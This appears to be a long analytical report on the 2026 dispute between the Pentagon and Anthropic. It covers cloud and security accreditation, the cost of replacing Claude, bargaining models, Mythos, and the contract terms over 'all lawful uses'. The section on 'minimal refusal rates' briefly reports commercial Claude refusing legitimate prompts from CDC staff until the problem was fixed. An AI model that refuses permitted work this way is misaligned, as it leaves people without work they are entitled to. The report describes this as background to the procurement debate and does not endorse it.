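An approved cloud service still needs an authority to operate on each network. The official responsible for the network weighs the evidence and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and can refuse a product that has passed every earlier check. On 28 February 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise a Claude model, eight months after Claude had received FedRAMP High. President Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology the day before.

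In the last step, cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of the model before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeal, calls the process "rigorous and multilayered". Anthropic had an interest in describing it that way, because it was arguing that the Pentagon could catch any hidden flaw, but the California court treated the existence of the tests as undisputed.

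A vendor gets its facility clearance once and then maintains it, but it must have every new release tested. Developers release new models several times a year, so slow testing leaves classified users with an older model than the public has. The delay also weakens the vendor, because the lead that makes its model hard to replace shrinks during testing.

### Renting an approved platform

A developer can skip much of this by putting its model on a platform that already has approval. FedScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic worked through authorised services because FedRAMP is awkward and expensive for newcomers. OpenAI reached agencies through Microsoft's government cloud, and Anthropic through Amazon's cloud and Palantir's software.

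Assessment costs less for software that runs on a cloud host's computers because the software can inherit findings from the host's own assessment. The host has already shown that its buildings are secure, that it encrypts data and that it controls who can log in, so the assessor concentrates on what the software adds. The same applies on classified networks, where building an approved data centre from nothing would cost a developer far more than a FedRAMP assessment.

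This can save time. The Pentagon, for example, began using Anthropic's Claude Gov through partners' platforms in March 2025, three months before Claude received FedRAMP High and the two Impact Levels. Anthropic didn't need its own classified cloud, but it still needed cleared staff to support the work, and it trained separate models because the standard versions of Claude may refuse to handle classified material.

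The host gains power in exchange. It chooses which models to carry, takes part in testing each new version and holds a contract that the developer may not have. The bargaining model gives a rough estimate of what this is worth. In the earlier example, the buyer and the vendor split a gain of 50 equally. Suppose that only one host's platform can run the AI model, that hosting costs nothing, and that all three parties must agree. Nash's rule then gives each a third of the gain, or about 16.7, so the vendor's profit falls from 25 to 16.7 and the buyer's net benefit from 65 to about 56.7. If a competing host could carry the model equally well, neither host could demand much, and the buyer and vendor would keep nearly all of the gain.

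A developer wants to be on more than one platform. Anthropic's page for government customers, *Responsible AI that meets government needs*, lists Claude on both Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, but lists the Claude Gov models only on Bedrock. That leaves Amazon in the stronger position for the work where few vendors compete.

Hosts also have interests of their own. Google sells Gemini to the same agencies that might use Claude on its cloud. It is also a large shareholder in Anthropic, whose brief names Google and Amazon Web Services as the only publicly held companies that own 10 per cent or more of its stock. Owning stock gives a host some reason to support the developer in a dispute, but a host with a large defence business has more to lose from angering the Pentagon than from dropping one model.

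The government can exploit an AI company's dependence on other contractors for access to classified users. Under ordinary procurement rules, an agency can remove a subcontractor by negotiating a change to the main contract, without dealing with the subcontractor. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth went much further and told every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. A California court later found that he had no authority to do this. While it lasted, the order put pressure on the companies that gave Anthropic its route to classified users, and Anthropic could not have replaced them quickly.

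### Who pays to enter

Most of the cost of accreditation is sunk, meaning a company can't recover it by leaving the market, and a vendor has to pay much of it before earning anything. The fees and assessments are small for a company that can train a frontier model. The larger obstacles are the time, the special models, the cleared staff who can do little else until approval comes, and the chance that an official refuses approval at the end.

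A company might not bother to get cleared. In the earlier example, once the rival had clearance, the incumbent cut its price and kept the account. The buyer gained 2.5 if switching was expensive and 15 if it was cheap. The rival gained nothing in either case, so it would have lost money by spending even 1 on clearance. A buyer that wants a cleared rival as a bargaining tool may therefore have to pay for the clearance or make approval easier.

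If the incumbent developer refuses a use that the buyer insists on, a rival that accepts it can win the contract with a weaker model. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" therefore gave other developers more reason to finish the approval process, apart from anything the department did to speed it up.

Incumbents have advantages beyond price. They know how to prepare a complete package, which matters because DCSA sends two-thirds of packages back. Their managers and engineers already hold clearances, and an agency can reuse their security evidence. A newcomer has to find a sponsor and learn the process through its own mistakes.

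The Pentagon controls most of the approvals a vendor needs, because DCSA, the Defense Information Systems Agency and the officials who authorise military networks all belong to it. The customer's own staff therefore decide which firms may legally make an offer, a power customers don't have in an ordinary market. The Pentagon can use it to favour vendors that accept its terms, by processing them first, and to discourage others. No evidence has emerged that DCSA used facility clearances this way against Anthropic, which the department excluded by a different legal route.

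But slow approval also hurts the Pentagon, because a vendor that hasn't finished the process can't serve as a fallback, however good its model is. The February order gave the department six months to stop using Claude. A company starting with no clearance and moving at Anthropic's pace would have needed three times as long for its facility clearance alone. The Pentagon could replace Claude on classified networks within months only because other vendors already had part of what they needed or could use an approved host.

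Slow approval of a rival lets the incumbent charge more. The rival with the low switching cost gave the buyer a fallback of 70 once it had clearance, compared with 40 before. Suppose the buyer is planning two years ahead and the rival has just begun the process. If approval takes 18 months, the fallback is worth 40 for three-quarters of the period and 70 for the rest, an average of 47.5, and the incumbent can charge 31.25. If approval takes three months, the average fallback rises to 66.25 and the price drops to about 21.9. In this example, the Pentagon's longer approval process unintentionally gives the incumbent a subsidy of more than 9 units.

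Security officials still have reasons to go slowly. A mistake on a classified network can expose intelligence sources or military plans, and the officials who approve a system answer for that risk but don't benefit from better prices or contract terms. An agency that judges them only by the breaches they prevent will tend to get more caution and fewer vendors than its negotiators would like.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

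The clearest improvement came at FedRAMP. GovWhitePapers, a trade site, reports that the average wait fell from more than 12 months in fiscal 2024 to about five weeks in 2025. FedRAMP reports 144 authorisations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and says it cleared its backlog. Its director told the programme's board in a December letter (FedRAMP, 2025) that the office was processing agency packages faster than its 30-day target. These times cover only the office's own review, so the full wait, including the vendor's preparation and the sponsoring agency's work, is longer than five weeks.

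Most of those authorisations came through the traditional route. GSA had announced a replacement, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Providers using it write fewer long descriptions of their systems and show, partly through automated checks, that they meet measurable security indicators. The first pilot produced 12 initial authorisations at the Low level from 26 submissions.

The programme also dropped a requirement that had favoured incumbents. Under 20x, a provider doesn't need an agency to sponsor it, so an agency can't keep an AI company out of the process by declining to back it. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) highlighted this change for AI services. In August 2025, GSA had already prioritised AI chat services that agencies wanted and that could meet the pilot's requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the FedRAMP priority list.

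In September 2025 FedRAMP (2025) expected to open the public version of 20x by the end of March 2026, but a government shutdown delayed the second pilot, and the first submissions under the final rules had to wait until the July to September quarter. The first entry-level certification came more than 17 months after the original announcement. In early November 2026 the AI search company Perplexity became the first to get a full certification at Class C, roughly the old Moderate level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). ChatGPT had a pilot certification in the same class, and Anthropic had begun the process for one of its products. Nobody yet had a 20x certification at Class D, the equivalent of High.

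FedRAMP 20x has widened the choice of vendors for everyday office work, but it doesn't yet reach the level Claude had in June 2025. It doesn't apply to classified systems. For those, faster FedRAMP reviews help only indirectly, by getting a company's security evidence in order sooner.

Some agencies have also changed when a vendor has to pay for accreditation. The Department of Veterans Affairs clarified in July 2026 that a cloud company doesn't need FedRAMP certification to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). A company that can win the contract first risks less money on accreditation. The Pentagon could reduce the risk for classified work in the same way by sponsoring promising vendors early, since the rules allow sponsorship during a competition if bidders need classified access.

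The best evidence of progress on the classified side is faster background investigations of staff. DCSA cut its investigations for high-risk posts, including those that need Top Secret clearance, from 157 days to 60, and for moderate-risk posts, including those that need Secret, from 68 to 40. These figures cover only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, and the Performance Accountability Council expects the times to look worse when it starts counting all of them. Pending investigations also rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 in the spring quarter. The gains came after average times for initial Top Secret clearances had grown longer from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2025, according to GAO.

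Evidence on facility clearances is thinner. DCSA had 247 cases pending in fiscal 2025, down from 482 two years earlier, and it raised its industrial security staff by about 19 per cent that year, to 479. The shorter queue suggests shorter waits but doesn't prove them. In its June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026) set a target of 14 days from receiving a package for 90 per cent of cases, and 30 days for the rest. If DCSA met that target, the Pentagon could bring in a new vendor mid-negotiation. But the target excludes the time a company spends preparing and correcting its package, and the agency allows an average of 45 more days to address foreign ownership or other risks.

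The plan depends on a new computer system, which DCSA wants in full use by the end of fiscal 2027. But Jones reports that the part for facility clearances isn't due until fiscal 2028. The plan leaves the sponsorship rule in place, so an AI developer that wants classified work still needs an agency or an established contractor to request a clearance on its behalf.

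## What it costs to replace a model already in use

Clearing a rival makes its model available, but the buyer still has to move its work to that model. In the earlier worked example, the cost of moving mattered more than the clearance.

Replacing an AI model means approving the new one, connecting it to other software, rewriting the old model's instructions, testing the results and retraining staff. Work that relies on the model may be slower or worse during the switch. In 2026 the Pentagon went through all these steps to remove Claude, under a deadline and during a war with Iran.

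### Changing the model and getting it approved

Engineers can change the model itself in minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* A source close to Palantir told the magazine, "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Software such as Maven sends text to a model and gets text back, so an engineer can point it at another model on the same network by changing some settings.

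The way the Pentagon used Claude also made it easier to replace. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Engineers can remove a tool that reads and summarises more easily than one that controls equipment.

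But the new model has to be on the network first, and Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating". Even installing Microsoft Office takes months, she said. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story from March. The Pentagon finished the whole removal in a little over seven months, so his range was too high for most of this work. The department probably moved faster partly because it grants most of the approvals itself and was in a hurry. A hospital or bank that had to wait for an outside regulator could not count on the same speed.

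### Prompts, people and contractors

Replacing the work that people have built around a model takes longer. Two people told Reuters that Maven contained many prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (chains of automated tasks) that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of the two said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

Even if the swap itself takes minutes, prompts may need rewriting afterwards. Ordinary code that Claude Code wrote keeps running after Claude is removed, but a prompt's author has usually arrived at the wording by trial and error on one model. The same wording may produce a neat table from that model and a vague paragraph from another. A senior official said in The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, that models gave different responses to the same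 prompts and that testers got better results by varying the prompts from model to model.

A prompt can give worse answers on the new model without causing a crash, so staff have to find the problem by comparing its answers with ones known to be good, then change the prompt and compare again. An office that never collected good answers for the old model has to create them before it can judge the new one.

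Staff also have to learn the new model's typical mistakes, which differ from the old one's. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers need a second look. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, expected slightly more of it early in the transition. People would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made new ones. Users with the most customised workflows would be the most exposed.

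A replacement model's mistakes could be serious here. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* cites a source who said Claude was mainly used to sift large volumes of intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day with a human still in the loop. At that pace, a reviewer has little time to learn what mistakes a new model makes.

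The slowest part of replacing Claude was probably contractors' software, because at first nobody knew which programs used it. Software companies buy from and build on one another, so the final user of a program may not know that it calls an Anthropic model. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explained that even taking an inventory can be complex. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August, five months after Defence Secretary Hegseth announced the ban, to report every use of Anthropic's products. Large contractors then had to ask their own suppliers. In April the drone maker General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) told suppliers to check all their orders from the company and be ready to confirm that they had complied.

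### The removal of Claude as a measurement

The Pentagon's orders gave about six months, and the deadline moved twice.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Date for completing removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, orders removal within 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies issues a nearly identical order, with a new 180 days | 29 September |
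| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | 1 September |
| 10 September | Under Secretary Emil Michael says about 90 per cent has moved | End of September |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | |

Some of the delay was administrative. Breaking Defense found that the Air Force took a month and a half to turn Davies's April memo into an order of less than one page. Preparation also took time. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department would need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

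Two reports give a rough date for the largest single move, that of the Maven work. Bloomberg reported on 25 May that the military was relying heavily on Claude in Maven for its operations against Iran. On 10 September Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". If "months" means at least two, the switch happened between late May and early July, three to four and a half months after the ban.

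The 90 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Michael gave it to Vincent for classified systems, but Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* quotes him telling Breitbart "over 90%" for all department systems. He didn't say in either case whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The remaining tenth may also have been the hardest part, since offices tend to move the easy work first.

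*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, summarises the BBC's report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. It puts the delay at about two months, although the delay was under six weeks counting from Hegseth's original date. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting, adds that several sources said Claude was still in use until early October, including for operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing them hurts.

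That is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. 정 and 吳 both describe Claude as part of the military's main data systems, and 정 names Maven, but neither says the October use happened there. Staff may have been using Claude in other systems that belonged to the last tenth, or parts of Maven may have taken longer than Michael said. Either way, the Pentagon missed even its extended deadline of 29 September by a few days.

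The removal took 220 days from the February announcement to the BBC's report. The technical work alone would probably have taken less time, because some people were not trying to go fast. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors were considering whether to move quickly to another vendor or to remove Anthropic in a way that would let them return to it later.

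Waiting was a reasonable bet in March. Suppose an office would spend 30 on moving, as in the earlier example, and sees an even chance that the two sides will settle. If it moves and they settle, it will have wasted the money and will have to pay again to go back. Waiting costs little until the deadline gets close. The bet failed because no settlement came, and on 25 September the appeals court upheld the exclusion, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

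In other ways, 220 days understates the cost. Claude kept running while the Pentagon prepared its replacements, so the department's most important systems were never without a model for long. A vendor that cut off service on the first day would have caused a much larger loss. An office also counts as moved once it stops using Claude, whether or not its new tools work as well.

The Pentagon has not published how much the removal cost. Saunders spoke of "a substantial cost" and a loss of productivity but gave no sum. Contractors paid part of it, and the government may end up covering some of their share, since the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors it would help with any necessary contract changes. The department has also not published how many staff hours the removal took, how many systems it involved or how many exemptions were granted. The removal shows how long a determined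 buyer needs to switch, but without these figures we can't tell how much it would be willing to pay to avoid switching.

### What users thought of the replacements

In March one contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor said career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. An official said staff were now using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do some of Claude's former tasks by hand, including searching large datasets. Developers had lost Claude Code, and switching to new AI agents meant losing the ones they had built to go through data.

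Officials were much happier by September. Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great". He said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael had recommended Anthropic's exclusion and led the talks that failed, so he had a strong reason to praise the transition. The people who complained in March also had a stake, because they had put months into Claude and would have to redo the work.

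Both accounts may be accurate, because they describe different models. The ChatGPT that Maven users tried in the summer was newer than anything the contractor could have tried in March. By summer, users had also had time to adapt their prompts.

Better evidence exists but is not public. At the start of March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon began testing rival models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. The testers were 25 "power users" in five military commands around the world who already relied heavily on the Pentagon's AI tools. A senior official told Bloomberg that some testers had expected to prefer Anthropic but pushed back less than the department had feared.

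Kahn expected these users to suffer most, so their reaction matters. But they were trying new models on a separate platform, which is much easier than losing the workflows they depended on. The official gave no scores or rankings and said only that the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation.

An official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription was far faster than government systems. The official was mostly complaining about features missing from GenAI.mil. Putting Claude on the portal would not have added those features, so the complaint is weak evidence about whether the replacement models are worse.

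### Why the next switch should be cheaper

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He said the military would have been stuck with that model if it "hadn't kept up with the frontier". In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) covered in March, he had already said of the AI vendors, "I just I want all of them".

A buyer with one supplier is exposed in the same way whether the supplier falls behind, raises its price or refuses a use. It is less clear what the Pentagon could have done about this earlier. No other model was ready for classified work in 2025, so to avoid the mistake of relying on one supplier, the Pentagon would have had to sponsor and pay for a second vendor while Claude was working well, which is hard to justify in a budget request.

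The Pentagon and its contractors did much of the work of replacing a model during the forced switch, and the Pentagon can reuse it. Other vendors' models are now on the classified networks under agreements the Pentagon announced in May. Contractors have had to find out which of their products depend on an outside model. Testers have a set of tasks for comparing models, and some offices have prompts for more than one model.

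Suppose 20 of the switching cost of 30 in the earlier example went on reusable things like these, and 10 on work the buyer must repeat with every switch. The next switch then costs 10. A rival worth 85 now gives the buyer a fallback of 85 − 10 − 10 = 65, so the incumbent can charge 22.5, down from 32.5. The buyer saves 10 per contract and recovers the 20 after two contracts. It would have saved just as much by spending the 20 on preparation and keeping its original vendor.

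Each time the Pentagon replaces a model, staff have to learn the new model's mistakes, and someone has to adjust and re-test the prompts. Keeping several models in use is also expensive, because the Pentagon has to test each vendor's new versions.

The Pentagon also becomes dependent on new models as its staff build on them. In May the department said that its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in five months, according to DefenseScoop. They did this before ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal, so Google's Gemini now has some of the advantage that Claude had, at least for office work. Officials want military users to have access to several models so that no company has a favoured position, but they also told Bloomberg that particular models may turn out to suit particular tasks. If users keep building on the model they like best or the one that best suits their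 task, the Pentagon could have several vendors and still find it hard to leave one of them.

### Mythos, a model without a substitute

All this assumes that another model can do the work. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to have hacking abilities well beyond those of competing models. Defenders could use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic was giving the model only to selected organisations.

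Less than two months after President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, the White House and Anthropic were discussing how to use Mythos inside the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told officials at the departments of Defence, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State, among others, that the government wanted safeguards in place "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", the Miami Herald reported.

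Politico reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model, according to Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026). Two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Pentagon's own National Security Agency was using Mythos.

The evidence for use is weaker than the evidence for interest. Reuters said in the Politico report and in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not confirm either story. An official at the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' technology, denied in Nextgov's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026) that the office was giving agencies access to anything. Still, Barbaccia's email shows that officials were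 looking for a way to get the model while the ban was in force.

In the bargaining model, the Pentagon's fallback for summarising intelligence reports was the value of another company's model minus the cost of switching. No available rival could find weaknesses the way Mythos could, so the fallback there was whatever agencies had before, which is the 40 in the earlier example. Switching cost doesn't matter in that case because there was nothing to switch to. The government could therefore rationally be tough about Claude and accommodating about Mythos in the same month, with the same company.

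Davies had allowed for this in March. She could exempt "mission-critical activities" from the removal order, but only "where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS. The memo told senior leaders to expect exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026).

The power this gives a vendor depends on how long its lead lasts. Michael told Bloomberg in May that he expected competitors' new releases to reach "similar capabilities" every month or two. He had reason to play the lead down, and Bloomberg noted that experts had argued Mythos was far ahead of other companies' models.

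If Michael was right, the lead was far shorter than the seven months the Pentagon needed to remove Claude. A buyer that reorganises its systems around whichever model is ahead will often finish after that model has lost its lead. Cyber defence is an exception, because much of a model's value there comes from fixing weaknesses before attackers get a model as good. An agency can gain a lot from a few weeks of access, even if a substitute arrives in the summer.

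Mythos helped Anthropic reopen talks with the Trump administration. Soon after the model's release, the administration and Anthropic's chief executive discussed working together for the first time since the dispute, Reuters reported. But Michael said in May that the Pentagon's own talks with the company were on hold because of the lawsuit, and the department kept removing Claude.

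## What the two sides bargained over

From autumn 2025 to early March 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over one clause the Pentagon wanted and two exceptions Anthropic wanted to keep. The "any lawful use" clause, also worded as "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes", would let the government use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic's terms ruled out some uses even if they were legal.

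Those terms were already looser for the military than for the public. By January 2026 they permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

### From a request to a rule

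The Pentagon first demanded "all lawful uses" during the GenAI.mil talks, and it wanted the clause to cover its contractors and subcontractors too. Anthropic seems to have given up its other restrictions before the hardest part of the talks, which left it with little to trade later.

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth turned the demand into a rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, reads that phrase as covering the safeguards vendors build into their models as well as their contract terms.

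After the memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, could no longer trade away the clause without going against a written instruction from his boss. Such a limit can help a negotiator, because the other side sees that asking for more is pointless, but it also makes a deal harder to close. In the same weeks, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it harder for himself to compromise. In January he published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. If he had given way after that, his staff and customers would have seen it.

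### The emails and the disputed telephone call

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language between 4 December and 4 March. Much of Amodei's case was technical. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that in surveillance work it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On 15 January he sent detailed proposals, which he said came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

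Michael called the proposed limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. He had a point, since software that can identify an incoming missile can usually identify an aircraft as well. But Anthropic had a reason to want the distinction. Missile defence is the case where a human may be too slow to help, and the company said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for it.

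Missile defence also produced the most disputed exchange of the negotiation. In early December Michael asked what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. According to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), Amodei's answer outraged Michael. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Amodei had said, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false".

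Michael later swore to a version of it in a court declaration of 24 March. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to a red line. In his earlier memorandum recommending the company's exclusion, he had described this as Anthropic claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

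If Anthropic did make the offer, it probably meant it as a concession, because a ban with exceptions is looser than one without. But the offer could be worse for the Pentagon than a fixed ban. Commanders can keep another system ready for a task they know is forbidden, but they can't plan around the unknown outcome of a phone call.

Michael has also given a different explanation of what went wrong, telling Pirate Wires that the real "trigger point" came after the January raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In his March memorandum, he complained about a question an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir. The question was about this raid, and he took it as an attempt to get classified information. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law or about Claude's performance.

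### The last draft

On 15 February Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language", according to *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and threatened otherwise to exclude it or compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

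The Pentagon sent Anthropic a new draft contract the night before 26 February. Anthropic said the draft made "virtually no progress" on the two prohibitions, as Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026) reported. The company also complained of "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to Local 10's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). The Pentagon was apparently willing to include some language on surveillance and weapons, but Amodei thought other parts of the text cancelled it, and he publicly refused the draft on 26 February.

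Talks continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March he posted that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people at the company also believed they had been very close to a deal.

The email fits poorly with both sides' public accounts. If the Pentagon could accept only unrestricted use, and Anthropic could accept only a deal with its two prohibitions, no wording would have brought them "very close". More likely, there was wording that each negotiator could almost accept, but the public quarrel had made it too hard to sign.

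Michael also had a financial interest in the outcome. He disclosed holding stock in xAI, an Anthropic rival that had accepted the Pentagon's wording, according to The Next Web, which cites the Guardian and ProPublica. The stock may not have influenced him, since the rule he was applying came from Hegseth.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It accepted the "any lawful use" language that Anthropic had refused (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March, after a public backlash, he announced amendments. OpenAI has published only parts of the agreement, so the table relies on those parts and on Tillipman's analysis of them.

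| Part of the agreement | What OpenAI has disclosed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful use | Who decides what is lawful |
| Weapons, surveillance, intelligence oversight, domestic law enforcement | Limits that refer to existing law and Pentagon policy | The Pentagon interprets both |
| Changes in the law | References to laws and policies "as they exist today" | How the freeze works in practice |
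| Technical safeguards | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, keeps its safety software and has cleared staff involved | What happens if the software blocks a lawful use |
| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | The Pentagon must not "intentionally" use the system to carry out surveillance of Americans at home | What counts as surveillance, and as intentional |
| Intelligence agencies (added 2 March) | The Pentagon affirmed that agencies such as the National Security Agency will not use the service without a new agreement | How binding that assurance is |

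The surveillance amendment looks like one of Anthropic's prohibitions, but it opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws", followed by a list that includes the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Tillipman concludes that the prohibition probably adds nothing to those laws as the Pentagon reads them.

The second qualification is "intentionally". If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and got back detailed profiles of 40 Americans, the Pentagon could argue that nobody had broken the clause because the analyst hadn't set out to monitor them. To close the gap, the contract would need a definition of surveillance that covered foreseeable by-products, or a procedure for handling them.

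OpenAI describes its limits much more firmly. Its spokesperson told Biddle that the signed agreement allows no use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. The first two limits are almost exactly what Anthropic asked for. According to Tillipman, the difference is that Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits that the government interprets.

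The contract files that The Intercept obtained in September 2026 do little to settle how strong OpenAI's version is. An amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI place its engineers with combatant commands and other military units to help staff use the system. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which might show whether OpenAI can check what the military does with its model, but the government blacked out the entire section.

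### "Minimal refusal rates"

AI models sometimes refuse legitimate requests because their developers have trained them to avoid certain subjects. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. A contract that allows every lawful use is less useful to the Pentagon if the model refuses lawful requests.

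The Intercept's files include a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, in which the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February agreeing to an expanded P00003. OpenAI says the phrase comes from an early draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final contract doesn't contain it.

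A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told its reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the final text with that passage visible.

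Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows what the Pentagon asked for about three weeks before its break with Anthropic. The draft fits Hegseth's January instruction to use models free of vendors' constraints. The General Services Administration has since proposed a similar clause for civilian purchases, which would bar an AI system from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of its vendor's "discretionary policies".

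### Google, xAI and the other vendors

Less is public about the other vendors' terms. In February the Pentagon was pressing all four of its AI developers to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). xAI agreed before Anthropic's deadline, and no limits that xAI requested are public.

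Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were among the eight companies in the agreements for classified work that the Pentagon announced in May. The announcement described the purpose as "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the others accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but this is a guess. One company, unnamed in Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. A Pentagon official told reporters that some of the companies didn't yet have formal contracts, according to the Miami Herald.

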